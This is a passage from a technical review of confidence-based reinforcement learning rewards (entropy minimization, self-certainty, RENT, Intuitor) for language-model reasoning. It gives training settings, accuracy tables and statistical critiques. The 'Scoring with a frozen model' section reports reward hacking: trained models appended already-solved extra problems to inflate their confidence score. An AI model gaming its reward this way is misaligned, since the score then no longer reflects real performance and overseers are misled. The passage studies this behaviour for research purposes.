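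Agarwal and colleagues trained on 2,048 responses per update, four for each of 512 prompts. Sequences were limited to 4,096 tokens, the learning rate was $10^{-6}$ and the KL coefficient was 0.001. They stopped training early based on validation accuracy, after about 100 updates. By then a run had generated about 205,000 responses, ten times as many as EM-FT, and had gone through the 35,000 mathematics prompts about one and a half times.

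Suppose four responses to one prompt have total token entropies of 60, 80, 90 and 130 nats. EM-RL-token uses the negatives of these totals as rewards, so the RLOO advantages are 40, 13.3, 0 and −53.3. The update raises the log-probability of the first two responses and lowers that of the last. If only the last response is correct, the update makes the model worse on this prompt, which can be detected only in step 6.

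The computation required for step 2 depends on the measure. EM-RL-sequence needs only the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens, which text-generation software can usually return. Summed entropy needs the full distribution at every position, so the code has to run the responses through the model again.

Some implementations split a large batch into several updates, and the scores go out of date along the way. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, for example, split a batch of 500 prompts into mini-batches of 32, so about 16 updates used scores computed before the first update.

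### Self-certainty and negative entropy

Self-certainty is the main alternative to the two EM-RL rewards. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) introduced it for picking the best of many sampled responses, and Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, turned it into a training reward. With $U$ for the uniform distribution over the vocabulary, it is

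$$\text{SC}(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{KL}\left(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\right) = -\frac{1}{T\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j \in V} \log\left(|V|\,\pi_\theta(j \mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

Negative entropy also measures distance from the uniform distribution, but with the arguments of the KL divergence swapped, since $-H_t = \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, U) - \log |V|$. Entropy weights each token's log-probability by its own probability, so very unlikely tokens contribute little, whereas self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight, $1/|V|$.

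With a vocabulary of three tokens, the two measures can disagree about which distribution is more confident:

| Next-token probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Self-certainty (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.394 | 0.934 |
| 0.5, 0.499, 0.001 | 0.700 | 1.667 |
| 0.5, 0.4999, 0.0001 | 0.694 | 2.434 |

The first distribution is the most confident by entropy but the least confident by self-certainty. The other two have higher self-certainty because they assign almost no probability to the third token, even though they are almost evenly split between the leading two tokens. Reducing the third token's probability from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowers the entropy by only 0.006 nats but raises self-certainty by 0.767.

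In a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, nearly all of the weight in self-certainty is on tokens the model would almost never generate. Self-certainty still usually rises when the top token becomes more probable. If the top token's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.99 and the other probabilities shrink in proportion, the log-probability of each other token falls by 3.91, and self-certainty rises by almost exactly that amount.

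Self-certainty equals $\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$ minus the mean logit minus $\log |V|$, so it is easy to compute from the logits. Its derivative with respect to logit $z_j$ is $p_j - 1/|V|$. For the second distribution in the table, gradient ascent would push the two leading logits up by 0.167 and 0.166 and the third down by 0.332, which barely changes the gap between the first two. Self-certainty has no upper limit, and as the leading token's probability approaches 1, the derivative with respect to that token's logit approaches $1 - 1/|V|$, whereas the gradient of entropy approaches zero.

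These properties make self-certainty risky to use directly as a loss. When Zhao and colleagues differentiated it, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. In the same comparison, training was stable when they used self-certainty as a policy-gradient reward. The gradient computation then treats self-certainty as a constant, and it affects the update only through differences between responses to the same prompt.

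But the reward version has the same limitation as EM-RL-token, because the score at a position doesn't depend on which token the model draws there. Zhang and colleagues state that a self-certainty reward lowers policy entropy for a softmax policy with a free parameter for every choice. That can't hold in every case, since the model would learn nothing from the reward in the earlier yes-or-no example.

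### Intuitor's results on mathematics and code

Zhao and colleagues' method, Intuitor, is GRPO with self-certainty in place of the usual reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model, for 58 updates on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition problems. Each update used 128 problems and seven responses per problem. In comparison runs, they rewarded either the correct answer or the most common answer in the group. In another Intuitor run, they used 3,200 programming problems instead.

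| Accuracy (%), Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Intuitor, mathematics | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |
| Intuitor, programming | 74.3 | 57.2 | 15.3 | 41.1 |

In mathematics, the Intuitor model came within about 3 points of the model trained on correct answers. Surprisingly, after training only on mathematics, it did much better than that model on code, both at writing programs (LiveCodeBench) and at predicting the output of short functions (CRUXEval-O).

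Intuitor's score on LiveCodeBench depends heavily on the KL coefficient. It scored 15.3 with a coefficient of 0.005 and 13.0 with 0.01, but 9.0 with 0.0001 and 8.1 with no penalty, both below the starting model. The model trained on correct answers used Intuitor's settings without separate tuning, so another coefficient might have helped it too. In some of the published examples, that model returned the placeholder from the prompt or refused to answer, so part of the gap is probably due to it not attempting the task. With Qwen2.5-7B, Intuitor scored slightly lower than the model trained on correct answers on LiveCodeBench (19.0 to 20.0) but stayed ahead on CRUXEval-O (57.4 to 53.8).

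Much of the improvement in mathematics came early. After ten updates, the 3B model scored 81.1 on GSM8K and 61.8 on MATH-500, slightly higher than at the end of training. Because scores can peak this early, there is reason to validate every few updates. Using 14 responses per prompt instead of 7 raised the final scores to 81.4 and 64.4, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to less noisy advantage estimates.

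The paper gives conflicting values for two settings needed to repeat the experiment. The main text implies a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ and gives a KL coefficient of 0.005, while an appendix lists $3 \times 10^{-6}$ and 0.0005. The KL coefficient is probably 0.005, because the scores for that value in the KL comparison are identical to the main results. The smaller learning rate is more plausible, because the paper reports that even $3 \times 10^{-6}$ was too high for Qwen2.5-7B and that $10^{-6}$ worked.

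Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) reran Intuitor on three models in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, testing each model's checkpoint with the best validation accuracy on twelve mathematics and science benchmarks. The average score rose from 24.0 to 34.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from 39.2 to 43.5 for Qwen3-1.7B, close to the 36.1 and 43.8 from training on correct answers. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it rose only from 24.7 to 24.9. That model gained 0.3 points on MATH-500, whereas Zhao and colleagues had reported a gain of 4. Intuitor's benefits therefore seem to replicate on Qwen models but are less certain on others.

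Intuitor may also be useful as a first stage of training. One pass over MATH with Intuitor followed by one with correct answers gave 67.2 on MATH-500, compared with 64.4 for two passes with correct answers. Averaging the two advantages within a single run gave 63.2, no better than correct answers alone. The two-stage result agrees with the Ubiquant team's finding that reinforcement learning still raised accuracy after entropy minimization.

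### Scoring with a frozen model

In Intuitor, the current model scores its own responses, so the scoring changes during training. Zhao and colleagues also tried a frozen copy of the starting model as the scorer, with 224 responses per update. After about 100 updates, the trained model had learned to append an extra, already solved problem to its answer. This confident extra text raised the average self-certainty, but response length jumped and validation accuracy collapsed. The run with the current model as scorer remained stable.

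Zhao and colleagues conclude that scoring with the current model prevents this kind of exploitation. Their other experiments cast doubt on this, since confident padding can raise an average whichever model computes it. When they first trained Qwen2.5-7B with the original settings and the current model as scorer, it too went on to an unrelated problem after solving the given one, and did so more often as training continued. They fixed this with a simpler system prompt, a lower learning rate and more responses per prompt. The usual prompt for the 3B model also includes an instruction to stop immediately after the final answer, which discourages padding. Scoring with the current model is still the better default, but at best it postpones the problem. Lu and colleagues found that accuracy eventually fell in their longer Intuitor runs.

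### RENT and the format-only control

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* presents RENT, short for Reinforcement Learning via Entropy Minimization. Its reward is the negative token entropy averaged over the response, again with GRPO. The settings of the three methods differ in several ways at once:

| | EM-RL | Intuitor, 3B model | RENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Summed entropy or log-probability | Averaged self-certainty | Averaged entropy |
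| Prompts per batch | 512 | 128 | 30 to 500 |
| Responses per prompt | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Advantage | RLOO | GRPO | GRPO |
| Learning rate | $10^{-6}$ | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ (probably) | $10^{-6}$ |
| KL coefficient | 0.001 | 0.005 (probably) | 0.001 |

The RENT team trained six instruction-tuned models, four from the Qwen2.5 family, one Llama and one Mistral, separately on each of five benchmarks. Except on GSM8K, each model trained on the same problems that later tested it, though without the answers. A control run rewarded only the correct answer format. Averaged over the six models, the accuracies were:

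| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | 78.3 | 58.9 | 31.5 | 7.2 | 23.5 |
| Format reward only | 79.0 | 60.7 | 34.7 | 9.7 | 29.1 |
| RENT | 80.7 | 63.8 | 38.6 | 12.8 | 31.9 |

RENT beat the format reward by about 3 to 4 points on each benchmark where the training and test problems were the same. The format reward alone produced a good part of the total gain, especially on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions where the starting models scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

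Only GSM8K tests whether the improvement carries over to new problems, and the evidence there is weak. Mistral gained 9.9 points more from RENT than from the format reward. For the other five models, the differences ranged from −0.7 to 1.0 and averaged almost zero. Some of those models had little room to improve, but Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct started at 74.5 and reached only 74.8 with RENT. The results support using RENT to adapt a model to a known set of unlabelled problems more than they support using it for general training.

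Each team found that its own measure worked better. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RENT averaged 57.7 over the five benchmarks and Intuitor 55.5. Most of this gap came from the 30 problems of AIME, where RENT scored 27.0 and Intuitor 20.0. A random reward of 0 or 1 gave an average of 52.8, compared with 50.2 for the untrained model. Zhao and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-3B base model for two passes over MATH and found that both measures reached a similar peak, after which accuracy held steady with self-certainty but declined with averaged entropy. The models and training lengths differ too much to tell from these experiments which reward is better. Zhao and colleagues' printed formula for the entropy reward has the wrong sign and would reward uncertainty. This is probably a misprint, since the smaller model they trained with this reward ended up repeating a single character.

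### Which tokens carry the signal

In RENT's measurements before training, confidence correlated most strongly with accuracy near the end of the response, but only weakly in the tokens of the final answer. This may be because a model that has finished its reasoning writes down a wrong result as readily as a right one. RENT still averages entropy over all tokens, so its results don't show whether a reward restricted to the end of the response would work better.

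Such a correlation can also be misleading, because a policy gradient compares only responses to the same prompt. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give an example with ten responses to each of two questions. On one question, nine responses are right and all ten have a certainty score of 1. On the other, one response is right and all ten have a score of 0. Across all twenty responses, a randomly chosen correct response has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one 90% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. Within each question, the figure is 50%, or chance. Every advantage would therefore be zero, so the model would learn nothing from training on these scores.

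Zhou and colleagues measured both quantities for five reasoning models on AIME and GPQA questions. In every case, certainty was better at identifying questions the model tended to get right than at separating right from wrong responses to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, all the measures were close to chance within a question. For two Qwen3 models and the larger of two Gemma 4 models, self-certainty did better than negative entropy, which was near or below chance. This favours self-certainty as a reward, but Zhou and colleagues computed it over only the 20 most probable tokens, leaving out the tail that dominates the full version.

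They also found, as RENT did, that the signal about correctness was concentrated near the end of the response. But for four of the five models, the final-answer tokens best separated right from wrong responses, which differs from RENT's finding. The difference may come from the choice of models, the use of another measure (the gap between the first and twentieth logits), or the comparison of responses to the same question.

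Certainty also depends on the kind of text. Digits, punctuation and mathematical symbols scored higher on average than ordinary words, and the later pieces of a word scored higher than its first piece. A response can therefore score slightly higher by using more symbols, whether or not it is correct.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO can magnify such small advantages. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a prompt stops contributing to training once the model gets every response right, because all the advantages are zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, removes such prompts from the batch. But confidence scores almost never tie, and however slightly they differ, the squared GRPO advantages add up to the number of responses. Almost every prompt therefore produces advantages of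 the same overall size.

| Average entropies of four responses | RLOO advantages | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.133, 0, 0, −0.133 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 0.1999, 0.2000, 0.2000, 0.2001 | 0.000133, 0, 0, −0.000133 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |

In GRPO, a score difference of 0.0001 nats, which could come from a few extra commas, has the same effect as a difference of 0.1. As training makes all the responses more confident, their scores tend to move closer together. RLOO advantages then shrink, but GRPO advantages stay the same size, so the model keeps receiving strong updates based on increasingly meaningless differences.

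*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues against dividing by the standard deviation because it weights questions unequally, and proposes Dr. GRPO, which omits this step. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, adds that dividing by a very small standard deviation can make gradients unstable. It also shows that Dr. GRPO's advantages are a constant multiple of RLOO's. For groups of four, they are three quarters of RLOO's.

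When the reward is a sum, leaving out the division can let prompts with long, variable solutions dominate a batch. A prompt whose responses differ by 300 nats in total entropy has a hundred times the influence of one whose responses differ by 3. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch is a compromise that controls the overall scale but preserves the differences between prompts.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward, because standard GRPO adds the penalty after normalizing the reward. If the scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.02, the division multiplies the reward by 50, so a KL coefficient of 0.005 has the same effect as a coefficient of 0.0001 without the division. The KL coefficients of EM-RL and Intuitor are therefore not directly comparable.

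Many implementations, including Lu and colleagues', add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid division by zero. A larger constant could also set a threshold for which differences are worth learning from. With 0.01 added, the largest advantage in the table would be 1.24 for the first group and 0.0099 for the second. None of these papers tests this use.

The constant can also make the advantages too small. The entropy reward of Zhao and colleagues, as printed, is divided by the vocabulary size. If the average entropies have a standard deviation of 0.02 nats, that division reduces it to about $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$. Adding a constant of $10^{-6}$ to this standard deviation would then cut the advantages to about 12% of their intended size.

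Lu and colleagues replace the raw scores with votes. They sort each response's token scores from highest to lowest and compare pairs of responses within several windows of this ranking. A response earns a reward of 1 if it wins enough windows against at least three quarters of its peers, and 0 otherwise. The size of each win doesn't matter, but a response has to be more confident across much of its length to earn the reward. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the final checkpoint averaged 39.2 over the twelve benchmarks, compared with 34.5 for Intuitor's best checkpoint.

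### Averaging the loss per response or per token

Intuitor divides each response's contribution to the loss by the response's length. According to the 2024 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Agarwal and colleagues don't apply this length normalization.

If a 200-token answer and a rambling answer that reaches Intuitor's 3,072-token limit have the same negative advantage, dividing each answer's loss by its length makes the update discourage each token of the rambling answer about one-fifteenth as much as each token of the short one. Averaging the loss over all the tokens together would discourage every token equally.

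For responses with positive advantages, averaging per response favours the short ones in the same way. The net effect on length therefore depends on which responses the reward prefers and on the reward's own length incentives. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that, with standard GRPO, training only on correct responses tends to shorten outputs, while training only on incorrect ones tends to lengthen them. The accuracy trends stayed the same without the length division, so dividing by length may affect output length more than accuracy. However, the rewards in these experiments came from checked answers, and a confidence reward can itself depend on length.

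Code does not always match the published formula. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* examined several popular open-source implementations of PPO, the algorithm GRPO is based on, and found that many divide the loss by response length, which introduces an apparently unintended bias. Dividing by a fixed number, such as the maximum response length, avoids this bias.

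## Comparing accuracy on math and coding

Intuitor, RENT and EM-RL differ in batch size, advantage formula and KL coefficient as well as in reward, so any of these can cause a gap between two published scores. Agarwal and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison of the direct loss with a reward. They trained models with EM-FT and with both EM-RL rewards on the same prompts and scored them on the same benchmarks.

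### Mathematics

The mathematics runs started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For comparison, Agarwal and colleagues also trained with labels, using either supervised fine-tuning or a reward for correct answers (with RLOO and GRPO). Another label-free run used their reward for the most common answer. The scores below are from the May 2025 preprint, and the NeurIPS abstract makes the same claims.

| Accuracy (%) | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME | Minerva | OlympiadBench | Average |
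|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of problems | 500 | 83 | 90 | 272 | 674 | |
| Starting model | 43.8 | 31.3 | 15.6 | 14.7 | 19.0 | 24.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.2 | 30.2 | 10.0 | 17.6 | 22.4 | 25.7 |
| GRPO, correct answers | 71.8 | 56.6 | 21.1 | 25.0 | 35.9 | 42.1 |
| RLOO, correct answers | 73.0 | 57.8 | 23.3 | 31.2 | 34.2 | 43.9 |
| Most common answer | 73.2 | 51.8 | 15.6 | 26.1 | 36.7 | 40.7 |
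| EM-FT | 67.2 | 51.8 | 14.4 | 33.1 | 34.4 | 40.2 |
| EM-RL-sequence | 67.2 | 53.0 | 21.1 | 30.9 | 35.6 | 41.6 |
| EM-RL-token | 70.8 | 57.8 | 18.9 | 30.9 | 35.9 | 42.9 |

Every label-free method raised the average by at least 15 points, and EM-RL-token finished one point behind RLOO, which used correct answers. EM-RL-token beat GRPO on AMC and Minerva, but it tied RLOO on AMC and solved one problem fewer than RLOO on Minerva. Agarwal and colleagues' statement that EM-RL outperforms labelled reinforcement learning on these two benchmarks is therefore true of EM-RL-token only against GRPO.

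EM-RL-token's average is 2.7 points above EM-FT's. Nearly four fifths of this gap comes from five more correct answers on AMC and four more on AIME, because the 83 AMC problems count as much in the average as the 674 from OlympiadBench. Of all 1,619 problems, EM-RL-token solved about 745 (46.0%) and EM-FT about 714 (44.1%).

Differences this small could easily come from the choice of test problems. If one treats a benchmark's $n$ problems as a random sample of their kind, a score of $p$ has a standard error of

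$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error is 5.5 percentage points for a score of 55% on AMC and 4.1 points for 19% on AIME. For the difference between two models, it is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The 2.7-point gap between the two averages has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and AMC and AIME account for three quarters of the variance. At 45% accuracy, it would take about 2,700 problems for a gap of that size to equal two standard errors. The improvement over the starting model is much more secure, since even EM-FT's gain of 15.3 points is about seven standard errors.

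### Coding

The coding runs started from a different model, Eurus-2-7B-SFT, which had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. The direct loss and the rewards gave clearly different results in these runs.

| Accuracy (%) | LeetCode | LiveCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of problems | 180 | 511 | |
| Starting model | 26.1 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 |
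| GRPO, correct programs | 25.0 | 25.8 | 25.4 |
| RLOO, correct programs | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.5 |
| EM-FT | 28.3 | 17.2 | 22.8 |
| EM-RL-sequence | 31.1 | 21.7 | 26.4 |
| EM-RL-token | 29.5 | 24.5 | 27.0 |

The LeetCode scores are weak evidence about which method is better. At 30% accuracy, the standard error is 3.4 points for one score and 4.8 points for the difference between two. Excluding supervised fine-tuning, the scores range from 25.0 to 31.1, a gap of 11 problems, or 1.3 standard errors of a difference.

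LiveCodeBench accounts for about 85% of the gap between the coding averages of EM-FT and EM-RL-token. Of the benchmark's 511 problems, EM-RL-token solved about 125, EM-FT about 88, and the starting model 94. The 7.3-point difference between the two methods is about 2.9 standard errors. EM-RL-sequence scored between them, 1.3 standard errors above the starting model and 1.8 above EM-FT.

That calculation assumes that each model answered its own random set of problems, but both answered the same ones. A paired comparison, which uses only the problems that exactly one of the two models solved, would therefore usually be more precise. For example, if EM-FT alone solved 20 problems and EM-RL-token alone solved 57, the gap would still be 37 problems, but its standard error would fall from 2.5 to 1.7 points, and the gap would be more than four standard errors. A reviewer with the results for each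 problem can do this calculation in a few lines of code.

However, this comparison is the most striking of the 21 possible across seven benchmarks and three pairs of methods. The chance that at least one of the 21 would show a gap of 2.9 standard errors by luck is at most about 8%.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that EM-FT failed on LiveCodeBench because its problems are regularly updated and may differ from the pretraining data. The dates don't support this explanation. The LiveCodeBench problems in this test appeared between May 2023 and May 2024, and the LeetCode problems appeared within that period, between July 2023 and January 2024. Moreover, EM-RL improved the same starting model's performance on LiveCodeBench. Another possibility, which the experiment doesn't test, is that early choices in a program, such as the algorithm, determine whether the rest will work, and EM-FT's gradient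 doesn't account for how a choice affects what follows.

### What else differed between the runs

The EM-RL runs had more responses per prompt than the main EM-FT run, a KL penalty and far more compute. One of the additional EM-FT runs removes the first two differences:

| Four responses, KL penalty | Math average | LeetCode | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-FT | 41.7 | 26.7 | 16.8 |
| EM-RL-sequence | 41.6 | 31.1 | 21.7 |
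| EM-RL-token | 42.9 | 29.5 | 24.5 |

With these settings equal, EM-FT matches EM-RL-sequence on math, so the sample count may explain part of the small gap there. It doesn't explain the gap on LiveCodeBench, which grows slightly to 7.7 points.

Early stopping may have favoured EM-RL a little, though its effect is harder to assess. The best of many noisy checkpoints tends to look better than it is, and EM-RL's longer runs produced more checkpoints to choose from.

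Variation between training seeds could add more uncertainty than the choice of test problems, which is all the standard errors above cover. The published table gives only one score per method and benchmark, so it doesn't show this variation. If repeated runs of the same method had a standard deviation of 2 points on LiveCodeBench, the standard error of the gap would rise from 2.5 to 3.8 points, and the gap would equal only 1.9 standard errors. The Ubiquant team found far larger variation between seeds in its one-prompt experiments.

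On LiveCodeBench, the three EM-FT variants scored 17.2, 16.8 and 13.7, all below the starting model, while the two EM-RL runs scored 21.7 and 24.5. If the method made no difference, the two EM-RL runs would still score highest one time in ten. The evidence favours a reward for coding, and EM-RL-token is the better supported of the two EM-RL variants, but a few repeated runs could still change that. In mathematics, there is no good reason to prefer either objective on accuracy alone.

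### Where all three methods failed

Agarwal and colleagues repeated the mathematics experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Accuracy (%) | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME | Minerva | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40.6 | 18.1 | 1.0 | 22.4 | 15.7 | 19.6 |
| RLOO, correct answers | 52.0 | 25.3 | 3.3 | 26.8 | 20.7 | 25.6 |
| EM-FT | 42.2 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 18.8 | 16.4 | 20.5 |
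| EM-RL-sequence | 41.6 | 18.1 | 7.8 | 18.4 | 16.6 | 20.5 |
| EM-RL-token | 41.0 | 18.1 | 5.6 | 19.1 | 15.6 | 19.9 |

None of the three gained a full point on average, while RLOO with correct answers gained six. All three lost 3 to 4 points on Minerva. EM-RL-sequence's average would have fallen without its six additional correct answers on AIME.

Agarwal and colleagues think Llama lacks some of the reasoning behaviours that Qwen models have before training, which makes its confidence a poor guide to correctness. But their Llama model was instruction-tuned and their Qwen model was not, so instruction tuning could also explain the difference. An instruction-tuned Qwen model did not improve in the one-prompt experiments either. Testing a base Llama model in the same setup would help separate the two explanations.

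The decoding experiments also show how noisy these averages are. Without any training, adjusting Llama's temperature at each token raised its average from 19.6 to 23.1, more than any of the three training methods did. But greedy decoding, which sharpens the distribution as far as possible, left the average at 19.6. It is hard to see why moderate sharpening would help so much when complete sharpening doesn't help at all, so part of the 3.5-point gain is probably chance.

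The other failure was on a task where confidence has little to do with being right. Given some statements about a person, the model had to predict whether a new statement would fit that person's values. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 65.9% before training, 66.0% after EM-FT or EM-RL-token, and 66.3% after EM-RL-sequence. A model's most confident guess about a person's values probably reflects common opinion in its training data, so making the guess more confident adds no information about the individual.

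These experiments used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so they give no direct evidence on whether the direct loss and the rewards would compare the same way at other sizes. Huang and colleagues' 2026 study also tested both, but on speech recognition. Rewards have been compared with each other on smaller reasoning models.

### Three rewards under one setup

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters with rewards based on self-certainty, response log-probability and token entropy, each averaged over the response. They used GRPO on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with 128 problems per update, eight responses per problem and a KL coefficient of 0.005. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 after 20 and 80 updates.

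| Accuracy (%) | Start | Self-certainty | Log-probability | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3, then 45.4 | Collapse by 20 | 54.0, then collapse |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 | 62.1, then 53.2 | 68.3, then 66.5 | 72.0, then 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 57.1, then 52.2 | 62.1, then 57.9 | 72.2, then 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2 | 63.0, then 67.0 | 61.9, then 66.5 | 66.8, then 67.2 |
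| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1, then 49.6 | 57.9, then collapse | 61.9, then collapse |

Zhang and colleagues describe a common pattern in which accuracy rises for about 20 updates and then declines, except in the mathematics-trained model. They consider the three rewards partly equivalent because all of them lower the model's entropy. Some early gains were similar. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B rose from 64.9 to 77.8 with self-certainty and to 77.1 with token entropy. But the rewards can also lead to very different accuracy. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B after 80 updates scored 26.6 points higher with token entropy than with self-certainty, a gap of about nine standard errors.

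The limit on response length explains some of this. Zhang and colleagues allowed 20,480 tokens on AIME 2025 but only 3,072 on MATH-500. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved half of the AIME problems but only 59% of the much easier MATH-500 problems. Training with token entropy raised its MATH-500 score by almost 20 points, while its AIME score first rose and then fell to 31%. The AIME scores are all multiples of 1/26, so this is probably a drop from 13 correct answers to 8, which is too small to be sure of. Still, these results are what one would expect if the training mainly shortened the reasoning, which helps when the limit is low and can hurt when it is high.

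Zhang and colleagues' examples show both effects. On one problem, Qwen3-1.7B reached the right answer, 9/256, after about 2,900 tokens, then hit the token limit while checking it by another method. After 40 updates with the entropy reward, it solved the problem directly. On a different problem, after 80 updates, it added up a list of terms to get $-5x$ instead of $-13x$ and gave its answer without checking.

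To measure the change, they counted 14 "transitional" words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps". With self-certainty as the reward, the share of these words in Qwen3-1.7B's responses fell from 5.4% to 3.4% over 80 updates, and in Qwen2.5-3B's from 0.7% to 0.3%. They think losing some of these words at first removes needless doubt, but losing more leads to overconfidence. The timing fits this explanation only loosely, because the share in Qwen2.5-3B had already reached 0.3% by update 40, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell by another 7 points after that.

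The instruction-tuned model lost accuracy with every reward. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its low starting entropy. To test this, they blended the weights of a base model with those of its instruction-tuned version. Self-certainty training improved blends with up to 15% of the instruction-tuned weights, but the 20% blend improved little or not at all. Starting entropy fell from 0.812 in the base model to 0.436 in the 20% blend, so low entropy was associated with small gains. However, adding instruction-tuned weights probably also makes the model better at presenting its answers properly, which leaves less for training to fix.

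### Right answers in the wrong format

Automatic scoring of mathematics usually takes the final answer from inside a box command, so a model that works out the correct answer but omits the box gets no credit. Zhang and colleagues separated correct answers from correct formatting for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500, in a run whose scores match those of the run with self-certainty.

| Number of responses | Start | 20 updates | 40 updates |
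|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right format | 260 | 288 | 261 |
| Right answer, wrong format | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| All right answers | 291 | 289 | 261 |

(The paper's table gives 235 right answers after 40 updates, but that is the number of wrong ones, apparently swapped by mistake.)

After 20 updates, this model would gain 28 correct answers if scoring required the format but lose two if it didn't, so the whole early gain came from formatting. Formatting may also explain much of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's gain on GSM8K, where its score rose from 26.5 to about 75 in 20 updates. The model probably had trouble presenting its answers at first, since it failed about three quarters of these grade-school problems despite extra mathematical pretraining.

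Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a broader version of this objection. They examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, three of them on confidence rewards, and compared each paper's score for the starting model with official or standardized evaluations. Most of the papers' scores were much lower. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model does under a better evaluation. Chandak and colleagues conclude that correct answer formats, worked examples in the prompt, better answer extraction and the recommended temperature could produce the same gains without training. The paper by Agarwal and colleagues is one of the seven, according to a secondhand summary by Baobao Algorithm Notes.

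Their starting score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B looks low. They report 43.8 on MATH-500, while the Ubiquant team reports 53.0 and Chandak and colleagues use 64.3, from a standardized evaluation. With 64.3 as the baseline, EM-FT's gain shrinks from 23.4 points to 2.9, and EM-RL-token's from 27.0 to 6.5.

This subtraction may understate the gains from training, because it compares scores from two different evaluations. One reader of *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a better evaluation might add 15 points to the trained models as well. Chandak and colleagues agreed that testing all the models in one setup would be ideal, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers had not released the trained weights. They defended the narrower claim that a gain is not evidence of better reasoning if changing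 the decoding settings can also produce it.

In Li and colleagues' temperature tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, EM-FT scored higher than the best decoding temperature. This partly answers the objection for that model, but formatting could still explain the gain.

A low baseline matters less when comparing EM-FT with EM-RL, since it inflates both methods' gains equally. Formatting could still affect the comparison if one method teaches the format faster. One could check this on LiveCodeBench by counting how many of EM-FT's failed responses contain no program that the scorer could run.

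### Random rewards and the opposite objective

Higher accuracy doesn't show that confidence was the useful part of the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with rewards that give little or no information about whether an answer is right. The table compares their gains on MATH-500, as quoted by Chandak and colleagues, with those of Agarwal and colleagues.

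| Training signal | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.2 | Agarwal and colleagues, RLOO |
| Correct answers | 28.8 | Shao and colleagues |
| EM-RL-token | 27.0 | Agarwal and colleagues |
| Most common answer | 26.5 | Shao and colleagues |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | Shao and colleagues |
| EM-FT | 23.4 | Agarwal and colleagues |
| EM-RL-sequence | 23.4 | Agarwal and colleagues |
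| Random | 21.4 | Shao and colleagues |
| Format only | 16.4 | Shao and colleagues |

The starting scores differ (about 49 for Shao and colleagues), so the gains aren't strictly comparable. But a model trained on random rewards reached about 70% on MATH-500, almost the same as EM-RL-token's 70.8%, so a gain of 20 points or more on this model and benchmark is poor evidence for any particular reward.

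Researchers disagree about why random rewards work. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, lists three explanations and considers the question open:

- The clipping in GRPO amplifies habits the model already has, in this case reasoning in the style of computer code.
- The model saw the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.
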